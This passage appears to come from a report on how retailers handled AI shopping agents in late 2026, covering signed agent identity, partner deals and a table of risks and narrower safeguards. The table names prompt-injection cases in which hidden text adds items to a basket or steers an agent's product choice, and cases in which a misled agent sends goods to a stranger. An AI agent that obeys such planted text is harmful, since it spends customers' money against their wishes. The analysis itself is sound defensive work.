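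A retailer could reverse the incentive by giving signed agents benefits such as fewer Captchas or a higher limit on page requests. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard card that could help, on which an agent states its identity, purpose and expected request rate. Kirazci works at Amazon, but Amazon also sells cloud services to companies that run websites and agents, so his involvement may be weak evidence of what its store will accept.

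Some retailers opened access to agents for the same season but set different limits. PYMNTS reports that the shopping channel QVC let agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sold through Google's AI tools but kept agents off its own checkout. When a shopper chose a Walmart product in Gemini, Walmart's own software, Sparky, handled the order from that point.

These companies showed that a large retailer could find an arrangement it was willing to try in 2026. They haven't published fraud rates for agents' orders, so outsiders can't yet tell from their experience whether the arrangements were safe. Retailers also face an easier problem with a partner's agent than with one that uses their site without an agreement, as Muse did at Amazon.

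### A narrower measure for each risk

The table shows the least restrictive measure that would address each risk on a retailer's own site, and whether the retailer could have used it on Black Friday 2026.

| Risk | Least restrictive measure | Ready in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief poses as a well-known agent | Check signatures on requests that use its name | Partly; only for agents that sign |
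| An agent reads past orders | Customer's confirmation by phone, or a limited token | Confirmation yes; shared token rules no |
| A misled agent sends goods to a stranger | Customer's confirmation of any new address | Yes |
| Hidden text adds an item to the basket | Customer's approval of the final basket | Yes, where the agent or shop requires it |
| Hidden text steers the choice of product | None | No |
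| An agent misunderstands the customer | Customer's approval, with easy cancellation | Partly; customers miss some mistakes |
| Card testing or password guessing | Limits on attempts by account, card and address | Yes |
| A patient thief buys once with a stolen card | Proof of the cardholder's approval | No; pilots only |
| Resellers buy up scarce stock | Purchase limits, or no agents for that sale | Yes, though resellers can use several accounts |
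| Agents overload the site | Limits on page requests | Yes |
| A customer denies that their agent placed an order | Signed record of the approval | Partly; few agents provide one |

None of the listed measures reliably prevents hidden text from steering an agent's choice, because the text may be on another site and the customer may approve the result. Refusing the agent's order would keep the retailer from processing that mistaken purchase.

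Proof of approval would expose a patient thief's stolen card only if the shop required it, and a shop that required it in 2026 would have refused nearly every honest agent as well. Blocking known agents wouldn't have caught this thief either, because one careful purchase through an ordinary browser looks much like anyone else's.
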